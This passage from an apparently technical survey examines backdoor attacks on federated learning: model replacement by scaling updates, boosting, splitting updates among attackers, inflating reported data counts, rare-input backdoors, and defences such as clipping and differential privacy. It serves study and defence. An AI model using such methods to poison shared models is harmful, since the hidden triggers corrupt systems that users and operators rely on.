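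Near convergence, honest updates therefore disturb the replacement less in the round of the attack and erase less of it in later rounds. Many services continue to train a model after releasing it, so this period, which is favourable to the attacker, can last as long as the model is in use.

Some backdoors also outlast others. The backdoor triggered by cars in front of a striped wall worked better than the one triggered by green cars. Among the sentence-completion backdoors, those with a common trigger phrase or a rare final word faded sooner. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that common triggers fade sooner because honest clients are more likely to have similar data, and so to retrain the model on it. One of the weakest backdoors, which made the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked for more than 20 rounds after a single attack.

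In the image task, the attack success rate fell soon after the attack and then rose again without further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the attacker, training at a low learning rate, finds a backdoored model very close to G. Most models immediately around it lack the backdoor, so the first honest updates move the global model away from it. But the attack has also moved the global model in the general direction of the backdoor, and later training often leads back to a model that has it. A defender who tested for the backdoor only during the dip could wrongly conclude that it was gone.

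The word predictor showed no such dip. The parameters tied to the trigger words hold the backdoor, and few updates change them if few clients use those words.

Dao and colleagues found that the attack's effect lasted even longer in text models. They ran replacement attacks for 200 rounds on a Reddit word predictor and on a model that classifies tweets as positive or negative, then trained for another 200 rounds without attackers. The attack success rate stayed above 95% throughout. The tweet classifier lost more than three points of accuracy when the attack began but later recovered. However, an attacker with 10% of the Reddit clients controls about 8,300 users, or roughly ten in every round of 100, and is far stronger than the attacker in the 2018 test, who controlled eight.

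Persistence also depends on settings that the server controls. Dao and colleagues tested an unscaled attack with different server learning rates. With a low rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to appear but lasted longer, because each round of honest training changed the model less. The 2018 image experiment used an equivalent setting, moving the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models in each round. An attacker who scales by 1/a cancels out the low rate for its own update, while honest clients still remove the backdoor slowly. The persistence of the 2018 image backdoors may therefore be partly due to this setting. This doubt does not apply to the word-prediction experiment, where the server used almost a plain average.

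The honest clients' training settings also affect how long a backdoor lasts. Lachnit and Karame reviewed 15 well-regarded papers on backdoor attacks and found that researchers had often tuned the attackers' settings but given little explanation for the honest clients' settings. In one case, the honest clients' learning rate fell sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it constant, the backdoor lasted up to 79% less time, but main-task accuracy fell by as much as 9.7%.

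They then looked for training settings for honest clients that would make backdoors fade quickly in general, and recommended a fairly high learning rate, small batches and ten passes over each client's data. Against A3FL, an attack that optimises the trigger instead of scaling the update, they cut the backdoor's lifespan by 98.6% and lowered main-task accuracy by 2.9 points. In the derivation, these settings make H larger, so honest training overwrites more in each round. But most of the 15 papers used two passes, and ten passes mean about five times as much training for each client, which is a real burden on a phone.

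Lachnit and Karame also tested FCBA, an attack that uses full replacement and spreads a pixel trigger over several clients. Ten of the 100 clients were attackers, and they attacked whenever the server selected them. When honest clients used the original settings and the server used plain averaging, the attack success rate averaged 52.6% during the attack and stayed above 50% for another 237 rounds. Main-task accuracy averaged 63.3% during the attack and 83.5% afterwards. When honest clients used the recommended settings and attackers chose their own to strengthen the backdoor, the backdoor failed and main-task accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing among ten classes.

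The 2018 finding that the main task does not suffer holds for a single well-made replacement near convergence, but not in general. Repeated replacement can do obvious damage, and an operator who tracks accuracy from round to round would notice a 20-point drop.

### Whether scaling helps at all

Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, studied how differences between clients' data affect backdoor attacks. They found that multiplying the attackers' models by 5 or 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly compared with no scaling, and lowered main-task accuracy.

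Zawad and colleagues' result probably reflects the number of attackers. In their standard set-up, half of the clients in every round are malicious, so ten of the 20 clients selected per round on CIFAR-10 would be attackers. If the server takes a plain average, a is 1/20, and full replacement requires the attackers' scaling factors to add up to 20, which is 2 each. Factors of 5 each add up to 50, and factors of 10 add up to 100. The attackers would then push the model two and a half or five times as far as full replacement requires, which could easily reduce accuracy. This explanation is a conjecture, because Zawad and colleagues do not give the share of attackers for the scaling test itself.

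Scaling also had little room to improve on the unscaled attacks in their experiments. When half of the clients in a round submit backdoored models, the average already contains a large part of the backdoor, and some of their unscaled attacks succeeded 96% or 100% of the time. Scaling matters most to an attacker who controls one client among many, and their results provide little evidence about that case.

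Zawad and colleagues add that privacy mechanisms such as differential privacy and secure aggregation make scaling difficult in practice. They are right about client-level differential privacy, the usual form in federated systems, because the server first clips each update to a maximum length. Basic secure aggregation does not limit the length of updates, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it makes the attack easier by hiding the scaled update from the server.

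### Whether a scaled update is easy to detect

In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write that model replacement produces highly anomalous updates, which robust aggregation rules can easily detect. This claim can be checked against Dao and colleagues' single-round tests. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten characters |
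|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.4 | 87.6 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 0.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.8 | 0.7 |
| Geometric median | 23.3 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 0.5 |

On the handwriting task, all these defences stopped the attack. On CIFAR-10, clipping and the trimmed mean stopped it, but the medians only weakened it and Krum mostly failed. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum treated them as a tight cluster. This failure requires several attackers in the same round, since Krum would reject a lone scaled update.

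A defence can also block the backdoor and still leave the model with low accuracy on its main task. When Lachnit and Karame ran FCBA against Multi-Krum with the original settings, the attack success rate was 7%, but main-task accuracy during the attack averaged only 14.2%.

Wang and colleagues are therefore right about a server that inspects or limits updates, at least if it uses a suitable rule. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked a different system, which used plain averaging and had no checks. That system was realistic at the time. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues wrote in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that federated learning applications used only averaging in practice.

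Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that a scaled model may seem easy to filter out, but argue that a strict filter would also discard useful updates from honest participants. They also showed that an attacker can train its model to look normal to a detector it knows about, though this weakens the backdoor somewhat. Such an attacker usually cannot scale its update fully, so it loses part of the advantage that made a single submission enough.

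### Whether a real attacker could do it

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) call model replacement highly effective but less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds. They argue that replacing the model undetected typically requires privileged access and precise control over aggregation, which attackers rarely have.

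This does not match the original experiments. Bagdasaryan and colleagues state that their attacker controls neither the aggregation nor the honest clients' training. The attacker does not set the weight the server gives to one update and needs only a rough estimate of it, as the tests with smaller scaling factors show. Wehbi and colleagues' argument about access to the client is stronger. The attacker must run its own training code on the device and change the result before the device sends it, which on a modern phone means defeating the operating system's protections.

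Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, examined what such access would require. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their protections, rent a network of infected devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and Google's checks for tampering, and keep the code compatible with an app that changes often. Just using the app would not reveal G, because the model in use on a phone is separate from the one in training. They add that a team with these skills and this access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

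On these grounds, they estimate that an attacker who manipulates updates could control at most about 0.01% of the clients in a large system of phones. Many studies assume between 20% and 50%. For an app with a billion installations, even 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones.

By this estimate, much of the later evidence does not apply to phone networks, including the tests by Dao and colleagues and by Lachnit and Karame, where 10% of clients were attackers. The 2018 word-prediction result remains relevant because it involved eight attackers among 83,293 users, just under 0.01%, and the single-attack test needed only one attacker to succeed.

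Shejwalkar and colleagues also conclude that plain averaging is much more robust in practice than earlier researchers had believed, but they tested attacks that try to lower accuracy on all inputs. When 0.01% of clients manipulated their updates, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10. Their conclusion does not extend to backdoor attacks, which are easier because the attacker needs to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs and wants accuracy to stay high.

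An attacker may need very few devices to replace the global model. About 24% of the available phones contributed at least once to the Japanese keyboard model that Daly and colleagues describe. If each phone were selected independently, an attacker with ten phones would have had a more than 90% chance of getting at least one into a round. Under a plain average, that phone would have had to scale its update by a factor of about 6,500 to replace the model. However, the clipping step in Google's differential privacy would have reduced such an update to the size of an ordinary one.

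Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this kind of attack unlikely in networks of institutions too, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Contracts discourage members from attacking, but they do not stop an outsider who has broken into one member's system.

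## 2018 to 2021: Partial boosting, joint attacks and false data counts

A client moves the global model by its effective weight times its update. Model replacement makes this product large by enlarging the update. Attackers can also split the enlarged update among several clients, or raise a client's weight by overstating how much data it holds. With a large enough weight, an update of ordinary size can replace the model.

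### Boosting only the harmful part

Bhagoji and colleagues named their 2018 method explicit boosting. The malicious client starts from G, trains towards the attacker's chosen wrong answer, and multiplies the resulting update by 1/a. Bhagoji and colleagues describe the method as independent of model replacement, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe it as a modification of their own method.

The main test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing and footwear in ten classes. Ten clients took part in every round, so the boosting factor was 10. One client tried to make the global model classify a particular sandal as a sneaker, and trained on that image alone. The model's confidence in the wrong answer was 63% in round 2, 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4, and the model still learned to classify other images well. Without boosting, even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the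 sandal in the client's training data had no effect.

When Bhagoji and colleagues targeted ten images at once rather than one, boosting reduced the model's general accuracy. In a test on census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, boosting reduced accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%, even though the attacker targeted only one person's record.

They therefore tried a second version, in which the malicious client also trains on ordinary data but boosts only the harmful part of its update. On the census data, this kept accuracy at 84%, with about 70% confidence in the wrong answer. The attack worked more slowly on the sandal, where confidence in the wrong answer was 17%, 34% and 88% in rounds 2, 3 and 4.

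A one-parameter example shows why partial boosting helps early in training. Suppose honest training would raise the parameter by 0.4 for each of ten clients, and the backdoor needs a further 0.5, so the attacker wants a total change of 0.9. If it boosts its whole update tenfold, it sends 9, and the average with nine honest updates of 0.4 is 1.26, which overshoots the target. If it boosts only the harmful part, it sends 0.4 + 5 = 5.4, and the average is exactly 0.9. Near convergence the honest part is close to zero, so the two methods send almost the same update. In a real network the two parts are harder to separate, because both kinds of training change the same parameters.

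Bhagoji and colleagues state that boosting the whole update does not work before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues agree that replacement works best near convergence, but they argue that a backdoor inserted by partial boosting does not last. They say partial boosting is equivalent to raising the learning rate on the backdoor examples, which makes a network forget what it learned before. The attacker would then have to take part in every round to keep the backdoor working. They recommend training with a low learning rate and then scaling the update.

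One of Bhagoji and colleagues' tests partly supports this objection. With 100 clients, ten of them selected per round, the backdoor was missing in some rounds with only honest clients. But the test covered at most the first 50 rounds of training, when a replaced model would also lose its backdoor quickly, so the timing may explain the result as well as the boosting method does. Backdoors from whole-update replacement do not always last either. When Sun and colleagues used it against honest clients who held correctly labelled examples of the backdoor images, it worked less well if the attacker appeared in every tenth round instead of every round.

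Neither 2018 paper compared the two methods under the same conditions. On the available evidence, partial boosting suits an attacker who takes part throughout training, such as a compromised hospital, while whole-update scaling suits one who may get only one chance late in training.

An attacker who participates regularly can also use the changes between successive global models to estimate what the honest clients will contribute. When the malicious client allowed for this estimate during its training, confidence in the wrong answer in round 2 was 82%, compared with 63% without the estimate. Subtracting the estimate from the finished update instead, as the 2017 lemma would suggest, weakened the attack and disrupted the model's training.

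The boosting factor also depends on the server's aggregation rule. Krum applies the selected update at full weight, so Bhagoji and colleagues needed a factor of only 2 against it. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. They did not boost against the coordinate-wise median, and the model gave the wrong answer with close to 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

### Sharing the update among several clients

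If k attackers take part in the same round and each has weight a, each can send 1/k of the scaled update:

each attacker's update = (X − G)/(k · a)

The server multiplies each of these updates by a and adds them, which gives k · a · (X − G)/(k · a) = X − G. The global model moves as far as if one attacker had sent the whole amount, but the norm of each update is only 1/k as large.

In the earlier example with ten clients, a lone attacker had to send 5 to raise the parameter from 2 to 2.5. Two attackers can send 2.5 each, and five can send 1 each. Early in training, when honest clients send about 0.4, an update of 1 hardly stands out. If all clients have equal weight, each attacker's scaling factor is 1 divided by the attackers' share of the clients in the round. Attackers who make up 10% of the round each need a factor of 10, whether it has ten clients or 6,500.

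Bagdasaryan et al. and Sun et al. both had attackers divide the update this way whenever the server selected more than one. This assumes that the attackers can coordinate and know how many of them are in the round. In a large network of phones, they would also rarely be selected together. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of the phones, a round of 6,500 would include an average of 0.65 compromised phones, and about one round in seven would include two or more. Even with two, the scaling factor would only fall from 6,500 to 3,250. Dividing the update helps far more when attackers control a sizeable fraction of the clients, as they do in many experiments.

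### Inflating the weight

In standard federated averaging, a is the server's learning rate times the client's share of the round's examples, and the server cannot check how many examples a client has. *BRFID* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, points out that the averaging rule depends on clients acting in good faith, even though attackers have probably already compromised some of the clients in such a system.

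Suppose ten clients hold 100 examples each and the server's learning rate is 1. The attacker again wants to raise the parameter from 2 to 2.5 and sends its unscaled update of 0.5. The honest clients send updates of 0.4 each early in training, but late in training their updates sum to only 0.03.

| Examples the attacker reports | Attacker's weight | New parameter, early | New parameter, late |
|---|---|---|---|
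| 100 (true) | 0.10 | 2.41 | 2.053 |
| 900 | 0.50 | 2.45 | 2.252 |
| 8,100 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 2.450 |
| 89,100 | 0.99 | 2.499 | 2.495 |

A false data count can replace the model more precisely than scaling can. The averaging weights must add up to one, so raising the attacker's weight lowers everyone else's. A scaled update leaves the honest contribution in place, which is why the parameter overshot to 2.86 early in training. A false count of 8,100 almost removes that contribution and brings the parameter to 2.49. The attacker's update is only slightly larger than the honest ones, so a limit on the norm of updates would not help.

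The attacker can also combine a false count with scaling. If it reports 900 examples, its weight is one half and a scaling factor of 2 is enough. However, a false count cannot raise the effective weight above the server's learning rate. If the server moves G only a tenth of the way towards the average, a client with nearly all the weight must still scale its update by ten.

*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) tested false data counts against the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The tasks were predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking part as a client, and recognising handwritten digits, with 60,000 images spread very unevenly over 100 clients. A single attacker sent the negative of the global model and claimed to hold 10 million examples, which gave it more than 99% of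 the weight on the digit task. Under all three rules, the model became worse than random guessing. The robust rules failed because they used the reported counts as weights, so one client held more than half of the total weight. The attacks aimed to ruin the model, not to plant a backdoor, but a client with that much weight could do either.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, described the same weakness and named it the weight attack. They expected a server to notice a client that claimed far more data than the others, so their attackers claimed only as much as the honest clients. In their test, twenty clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-10. Honest clients held 2,500 images each, and attackers held 100 but reported 2,500. The attackers trained normally, so the only harm came from giving their poorly trained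 models the same weight in the average as honest ones.

With 40% attackers, this lowered accuracy by about 20% under Multi-Krum and under FABA, a rule that discards the updates furthest from the mean. Flipped labels and reversed updates lowered it by only 2% to 5%. With 50% attackers, training did not converge under either rule, and accuracy was about 20%. Accuracy was higher under the median and under Zeno, which tests updates on a small clean dataset, but still about 10% below the accuracy without attackers.

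Some of that loss probably comes from the smaller training set rather than the false counts, since the system has about half as much data when half of the clients hold 100 images instead of 2,500. The experiment better shows how much weight an attacker can gain by reporting a plausible false count. One attacker with 100 images, among 19 honest clients with 2,500 each, would have a weight of 1/476 if it reported truthfully and 1/20 if it reported 2,500. The false report would reduce the scaling factor needed to replace the model from 476 to 20.

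Multi-Metrics, a backdoor defence from 2023, also has this weakness. It keeps the 30% of updates that look most typical and averages them, weighted by the clients' reported data counts. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hammer and Anvil* that a malicious client that passes the filter can claim a very large dataset and replace the global model. With 20 clients, six updates pass. If one of those six clients reports 100 times as many examples as each of the others, its update gets 95% of the weight. The filter examines only the updates, so the false count does not make the attacker easier to detect.

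### Equal, capped and verified weights

The simplest remedy is to ignore the reported counts and weight all clients equally. This does little harm when clients hold similar amounts of data. Portnoy and colleagues tested clients with dissimilar amounts and found that equal weights lowered accuracy even without an attack, most of all with the median. Equal weights also give a client with 100 images as much influence as one with 2,500, which is the kind of influence attackers in the weight attack sought by reporting false counts. Equal weights don't protect against scaling either, because the 2017 lemma holds for any fixed nonzero weights.

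Many researchers avoid the problem by testing only clients with equal amounts of data. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) does so explicitly, on the grounds that attackers could exploit differences in dataset size. Results from these tests may not apply to a server that trusts the data counts that clients report.

Portnoy and colleagues propose capping the number of examples counted for each client. The server decides what share of clients might be dishonest and how much of the total weight they may hold together. It then finds the highest cap that keeps the clients with the largest counts, up to that share of clients, within the weight limit. In the example, the server might allow for one dishonest client in ten and limit it to half of the weight. The cap is then 900, because the other clients have 900 examples in total. An attacker who claims 8,100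 examples, or 10 million, is counted as having 900.

A limit of one half is meant for the median and the trimmed mean, which can tolerate attackers with less than half the weight. With the cap in place, both kept training stable on the Shakespeare task even when 10% of clients attacked. The mean has no such tolerance, and a client with half the weight can replace the model with a scaling factor of only 2. *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (2022), the journal version of the paper, reports that when the server used the mean on the digit task, equal weights did better than the cap in three of four attacks and were sometimes the only option that let the model converge. A server that uses the mean could set a stricter limit. Limiting one client to 20% of the weight in the example would lower the cap to 225, but the attacker could still replace the model with a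 factor of 5.

A cap lowers accuracy when it reduces the weight of honest clients with a lot of data. At the setting Portnoy and colleagues chose, accuracy without an attack was about the same as with full weights. Allowing for more attackers requires a lower cap, which can slow training and reduce accuracy. Portnoy and colleagues also warn that this choice can be unfair to clients with unusual data, whom the server may mistake for attackers.

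Another option is to learn the weights during training. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights and the model together to reduce the weighted training error, instead of fixing the weights in advance by data count. But the method depends on each client's error on its own data, which the server cannot measure directly.

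Verified counts would let honest clients keep their full weights, so they need not reduce accuracy. But counts are hard to verify without exposing the data. Hospitals could agree to an outside audit of their records, but phone users could hardly do the same. Cryptographic proofs can help only if they cover the count itself. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), for example, each client proves how similar its model is to a benchmark model, and the server weights the accepted models by training-set size. The similarity proof does not establish how many examples the client used. Even if clients had to prove their counts, they could copy or invent records to reach any number they like.

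## 2019 to 2022: Limiting the size of each update

Equal or capped weights limit how much one client's update counts in the average, while norm clipping limits the size of the update itself. The server shortens any update that exceeds a set length. This prevents one client from replacing the model with a single scaled update, unless the attacker's model is already very close to G. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether clipping also keeps out backdoors that an attacker builds up over many rounds.

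### How clipping works

The norm of an update u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Given a bound M, the server replaces each update with

clip(u) = u · min(1, M/‖u‖)

An update with a norm of M or less does not change. A longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length M. In one round, a client can therefore move G by at most

a · M

If k attackers with the same weight take part, they can move it by at most k · a · M.

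In the example with ten clients, the attacker sends 5 to raise the parameter by 0.5. With M = 0.6, the server cuts the 5 to 0.6, which raises the parameter by only 0.06. The unscaled update of 0.5 would have raised it by 0.05, so scaling gains the attacker only 0.01. A larger scaling factor would not help, because the server would cut that update to 0.6 as well. Honest updates of 0.4 pass unchanged.

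The limit holds only if the server controls the weight a. Otherwise, a client can report a false data count, gain nearly all the weight, and move the global model G by almost M.

A server could reject long updates instead of shortening them. In the example, it would discard the attacker's update of 5. But it would also discard an honest update of 0.8, while clipping would keep three quarters of it. Sun and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent against an attacker who knows the bound, because that attacker never exceeds it.

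### The 2019 test

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on digits from EMNIST, a handwriting dataset that records the writer of each image. Its 3,383 writers served as the clients, and the server chose 30 per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s only when they came from 30 particular writers, about 300 images in all. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers.

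One attacker took part in every round. It knew the bound and trained its model so that the scaled update would fit within it. With a = 1/30, bounds of 3, 5 and 10 let it move G by 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, which is less than any of these bounds.

A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model weakened the backdoor further and slightly reduced accuracy. Sun and colleagues also varied the number of writers the backdoor covered from 10 to 50, at a bound of 10, and found that covering more writers made the backdoor harder to insert.

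Clipping probably worked because it held the attacker's contribution below what honest clients could undo by training on correctly labelled 7s. Their training removed part of the backdoor in every round. The limit of a · M does not explain the success by itself, since at 0.1 per round the attacker could move the model by up to 10 in 100 rounds if nothing pushed it back.

Sun and colleagues gave no method for choosing the bound, and they suggested that an attacker who planned across several rounds might do better than the one they studied.

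### The replication and the 2018 test

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the test with a different backdoor. Their attacker turned one corner pixel of a digit white and labelled the image as 0. The server chose 24 of 2,400 clients per round, always including one attacker. After 300 rounds without a defence, the attack success rate was about 88%. Clipping reduced it to 37% with a bound of 5 and to 7% with a bound of 3, and main-task accuracy stayed around 90%.

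They then tried clipping on other tasks, again with one attacker in every round. The CIFAR-10 backdoor made the model label red cars as cats. On Reddit, the attacker chose the last word of three sentences about London, and on Twitter it made the model classify any tweet containing "I feel great" as negative. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Task | Bound | No defence | Clipping | Clipping with a little noise |
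|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 88 | 37 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90 | 26 | 14 |
| Reddit word prediction | 10 | 78 to 83 | 60 to 70 | 55 to 60 |
| Tweet classification | 15 | 95 | 43 | 35 |

Clipping helped in every case, but it stopped the attack only on the digit model, and only at the tighter bound. It helped the word predictor least. The server chose about ten Reddit users per round, so the attacker could move that model by about 1 in a single round, compared with 0.125 for the digit model at a bound of 3. These distances are not strictly comparable because the models differ in size, but the looser limit probably explains part of the difference.

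More attackers weaken the defence, as the formula k · a · M implies. When 50 of 100 clients attacked the digit model in every round, clipping at 5 reduced the attack success rate from about 98% to 47%, and main-task accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. In the same situation on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was still 68%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested clipping and noise together in 2018, on their Reddit word predictor with 1,000 participants per round. The attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Five of their ten backdoor sentences needed updates longer than the clipping bound of 15, while others worked very well within it. Bounds low enough and noise strong enough to defeat the attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

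Attackers making up 5% of participants could be enough because their bounded updates add up. Under a plain average with a bound of 15, one participant in 1,000 could move G by only 0.015, but 50 together could move it by 0.75. The scaled "pasta from Astoria is delicious" update described earlier came from a backdoored model about 0.67 (53.3/80) away from G. The settings may not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that 50 attackers could cover that distance in one round without exceeding the bound.

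### What a tight bound costs

Some backdoors need only a small change to the model, so a bound that stops all of them must be so low that it also shortens honest updates. The ten-client example shows this early in training, when nine honest clients each send 0.4 and the attacker sends 5.

| Bound | Movement from honest clients | Movement from the attacker | Attacker's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
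| None | 0.36 | 0.50 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 10% |

Lowering the bound to 0.4 does not shrink the honest clients' updates. Below 0.4, their updates shrink in proportion to the attacker's, so the attacker's share of the change to the model stays at a tenth, equal to its share of the clients, and the model learns more slowly. At a bound of 0.2, this round achieves half as much honest training as at 0.4.

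Near convergence, honest updates mostly cancel out, but the attacker's clipped updates, though small, all point in the same direction and add up. A limit on update size strict enough to prevent this would also stop the training.

Clipping also affects some honest clients more than others. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) found that clients with more data generally sent longer updates, because more training takes a model further from its starting point. A tight bound would therefore shorten the updates of the clients with the most data.

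### Noise and differential privacy

After clipping, a server can add random noise to the combined update. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would largely hide the attacker's contribution of 0.06 but leave the honest clients' 0.36 clearly visible. Late in training, when the honest contribution is only 0.003, the same noise would hide that too. Noise therefore works best while honest clients still agree on a direction, and too much noise prevents the model from converging.

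Sun and colleagues chose the amount of noise by experiment and report it as 0.025. They call this value the variance in the text, but in a figure they use the usual symbol for the standard deviation. The noise would be about six times as strong if 0.025 is the variance, so anyone repeating the test would have to try both.

Clipping and noise are also the two steps of client-level differential privacy. Its formal condition compares training with and without one particular client. For every possible outcome,

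P(outcome with the client) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without the client) + δ

Here ε measures the privacy lost over all of training, with smaller values giving more protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Clipping is necessary because a fixed amount of noise cannot hide a contribution of unlimited size.

The condition also applies to the outcome that the final model contains the backdoor, so it limits what one attacker can achieve, but only loosely. With ε = 3, e^ε is about 20, so a backdoor that had a 1% chance of arising by accident could have a 20% chance with the attacker present. With two attackers, the exponent doubles and the factor rises to about 400, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Any protection against larger groups must come from the practical effect of clipping and noise, which only experiments can measure.

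The noise in the 2019 test was too weak to give a useful privacy guarantee. Naseri and colleagues explain that the privacy loss adds up from round to round, so ε becomes very large by the end of training. They therefore also tested noise strong enough for real privacy.

| Task | ε | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy | Main-task accuracy under attack, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 6% | 78% | 92% |
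| CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 8% | 78% | 84% |
| Reddit word prediction | 1.2 | 39% to 50% | 16% | about 20% |
| Tweet classification | 2.2 | 15% | 55% | 80% |

They conclude that differential privacy defends against backdoors better than clipping or weak noise. The attack success rates in these tests support that, but differential privacy also greatly reduces accuracy. The tweet classifier chooses between two answers, so at 55% accuracy it is nearly useless. On the digits, clipping alone at a bound of 3 kept the attack success rate to 7% with accuracy around 90%, which is almost the same protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Differential privacy at a weaker setting of ε = 8 left the attack success rate on the digits at 38%, no better than clipping alone at a bound of 5.

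Differential privacy is easier to justify when a system needs privacy anyway. Clipping alone does not prevent anyone from inferring facts about a client's data. A server that already uses client-level differential privacy, as Google's does for its keyboard models, gets the protection of clipping without any additional mechanism.

In local differential privacy, each client adds noise during its own training. An attacker who controls its client's software can skip this step, so that the noise weakens only the honest clients' training. Naseri and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better when the attacker skipped the noise than when there was no defence.

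### Backdoors on rare inputs

If clipping works because honest clients' updates undo the backdoor between attacks, it should fail against a backdoor that those updates rarely affect. *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* tested this idea in 2020.

Wang and colleagues chose inputs from the tails of the data distribution, which a model would normally get right but which hardly ever occur in training or test data. A set of examples is a "p-edge-case" set if each input in it has probability at most p, for some small p above zero. They collected such examples for five tasks.

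| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare inputs | Attacker's label or word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated class |
| Tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
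| Reddit word prediction | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | An unfavourable word |

The simplest attacker only changed its training data and otherwise trained like an honest client. A stronger attacker also controlled its training and kept its model close to G. The strongest did the same, then scaled the resulting update as far as the bound allowed. The main tests of defences covered the airliners, digits and tweets, with one attacker taking part in every tenth round.

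The two stronger attacks got past every defence tested, including clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and a geometric median. Clipping only slowed the weaker attack, in which the attacker changes only its data. Wang and colleagues suggest that such an attacker can add a small part of the backdoor each time it takes part. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped this weaker attack on the photographs, because training on the unusual images produced conspicuously long updates.

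The digit experiment is close enough to the 2019 one to compare, since both used the same dataset, the same number of clients in total and per round, and an attacker who wanted 7s read as 1s. Wang and colleagues set a tighter bound, 2 instead of 3, and let the attacker take part a tenth as often, yet the backdoor survived. The most important difference was probably the attacker's 7s, which came from priests' handwriting of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that no honest client held. The networks also differed, and the later attack started from a model that was already 88% accurate, which helps the attacker.

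Another experiment supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare examples, correctly labelled. The attack weakened on all five tasks as honest clients held more of these examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. A few clients with the right data may therefore not be enough to stop it.

They also proved that backdoors can lie close to an honest model. Suppose an attacker could make a network misclassify b chosen inputs by altering each of them slightly, by at most r. Then there is a change to the weights of a single layer, of size at most

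r · √b / ρ

that makes the network misclassify the same inputs unaltered and leaves its answers to all the training inputs as they were. The number ρ measures how distinctly the layer responds to different inputs. Most neural networks are vulnerable to small alterations of this kind, so the theorem suggests that nearby backdoors are common. If one lies within a · M of G, an attacker can in principle insert it in a single round despite clipping.

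However, the theorem covers only fully connected networks with a layer that has at least as many units as there are inputs to consider. For tens of thousands of training images, that layer would be unusually wide. So the experiments are better evidence than the proof that the problem affects ordinary networks.

Stronger defences disadvantaged honest clients with unusual data. In one test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes. Krum never selected these clients' updates, and Multi-Krum selected them only occasionally. Adding enough noise removed the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other images. Wang and colleagues see this as a conflict between robustness and fairness, because the server has no simple way to tell a rare honest example from a rare malicious one.

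Smaller networks were harder to backdoor, which fits the idea that a backdoor uses spare capacity. They were also less accurate on the main task.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Wang and colleagues report that their attacks work if 0.5% to 1% of all clients are malicious. The limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for phone networks in 2021 are lower, at 0.01% for attackers who manipulate updates and about 0.1% for those who only change data.

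With these limits in mind, they tested clipping under conditions closer to a large phone network. They divided handwritten characters among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000 and a set of shopping records among 5,000, and chose 25 or 50 clients per round. Their strongest attacker trained its model to make more errors, then scaled its update so that its length equalled the clipping bound, which the attacker knew.

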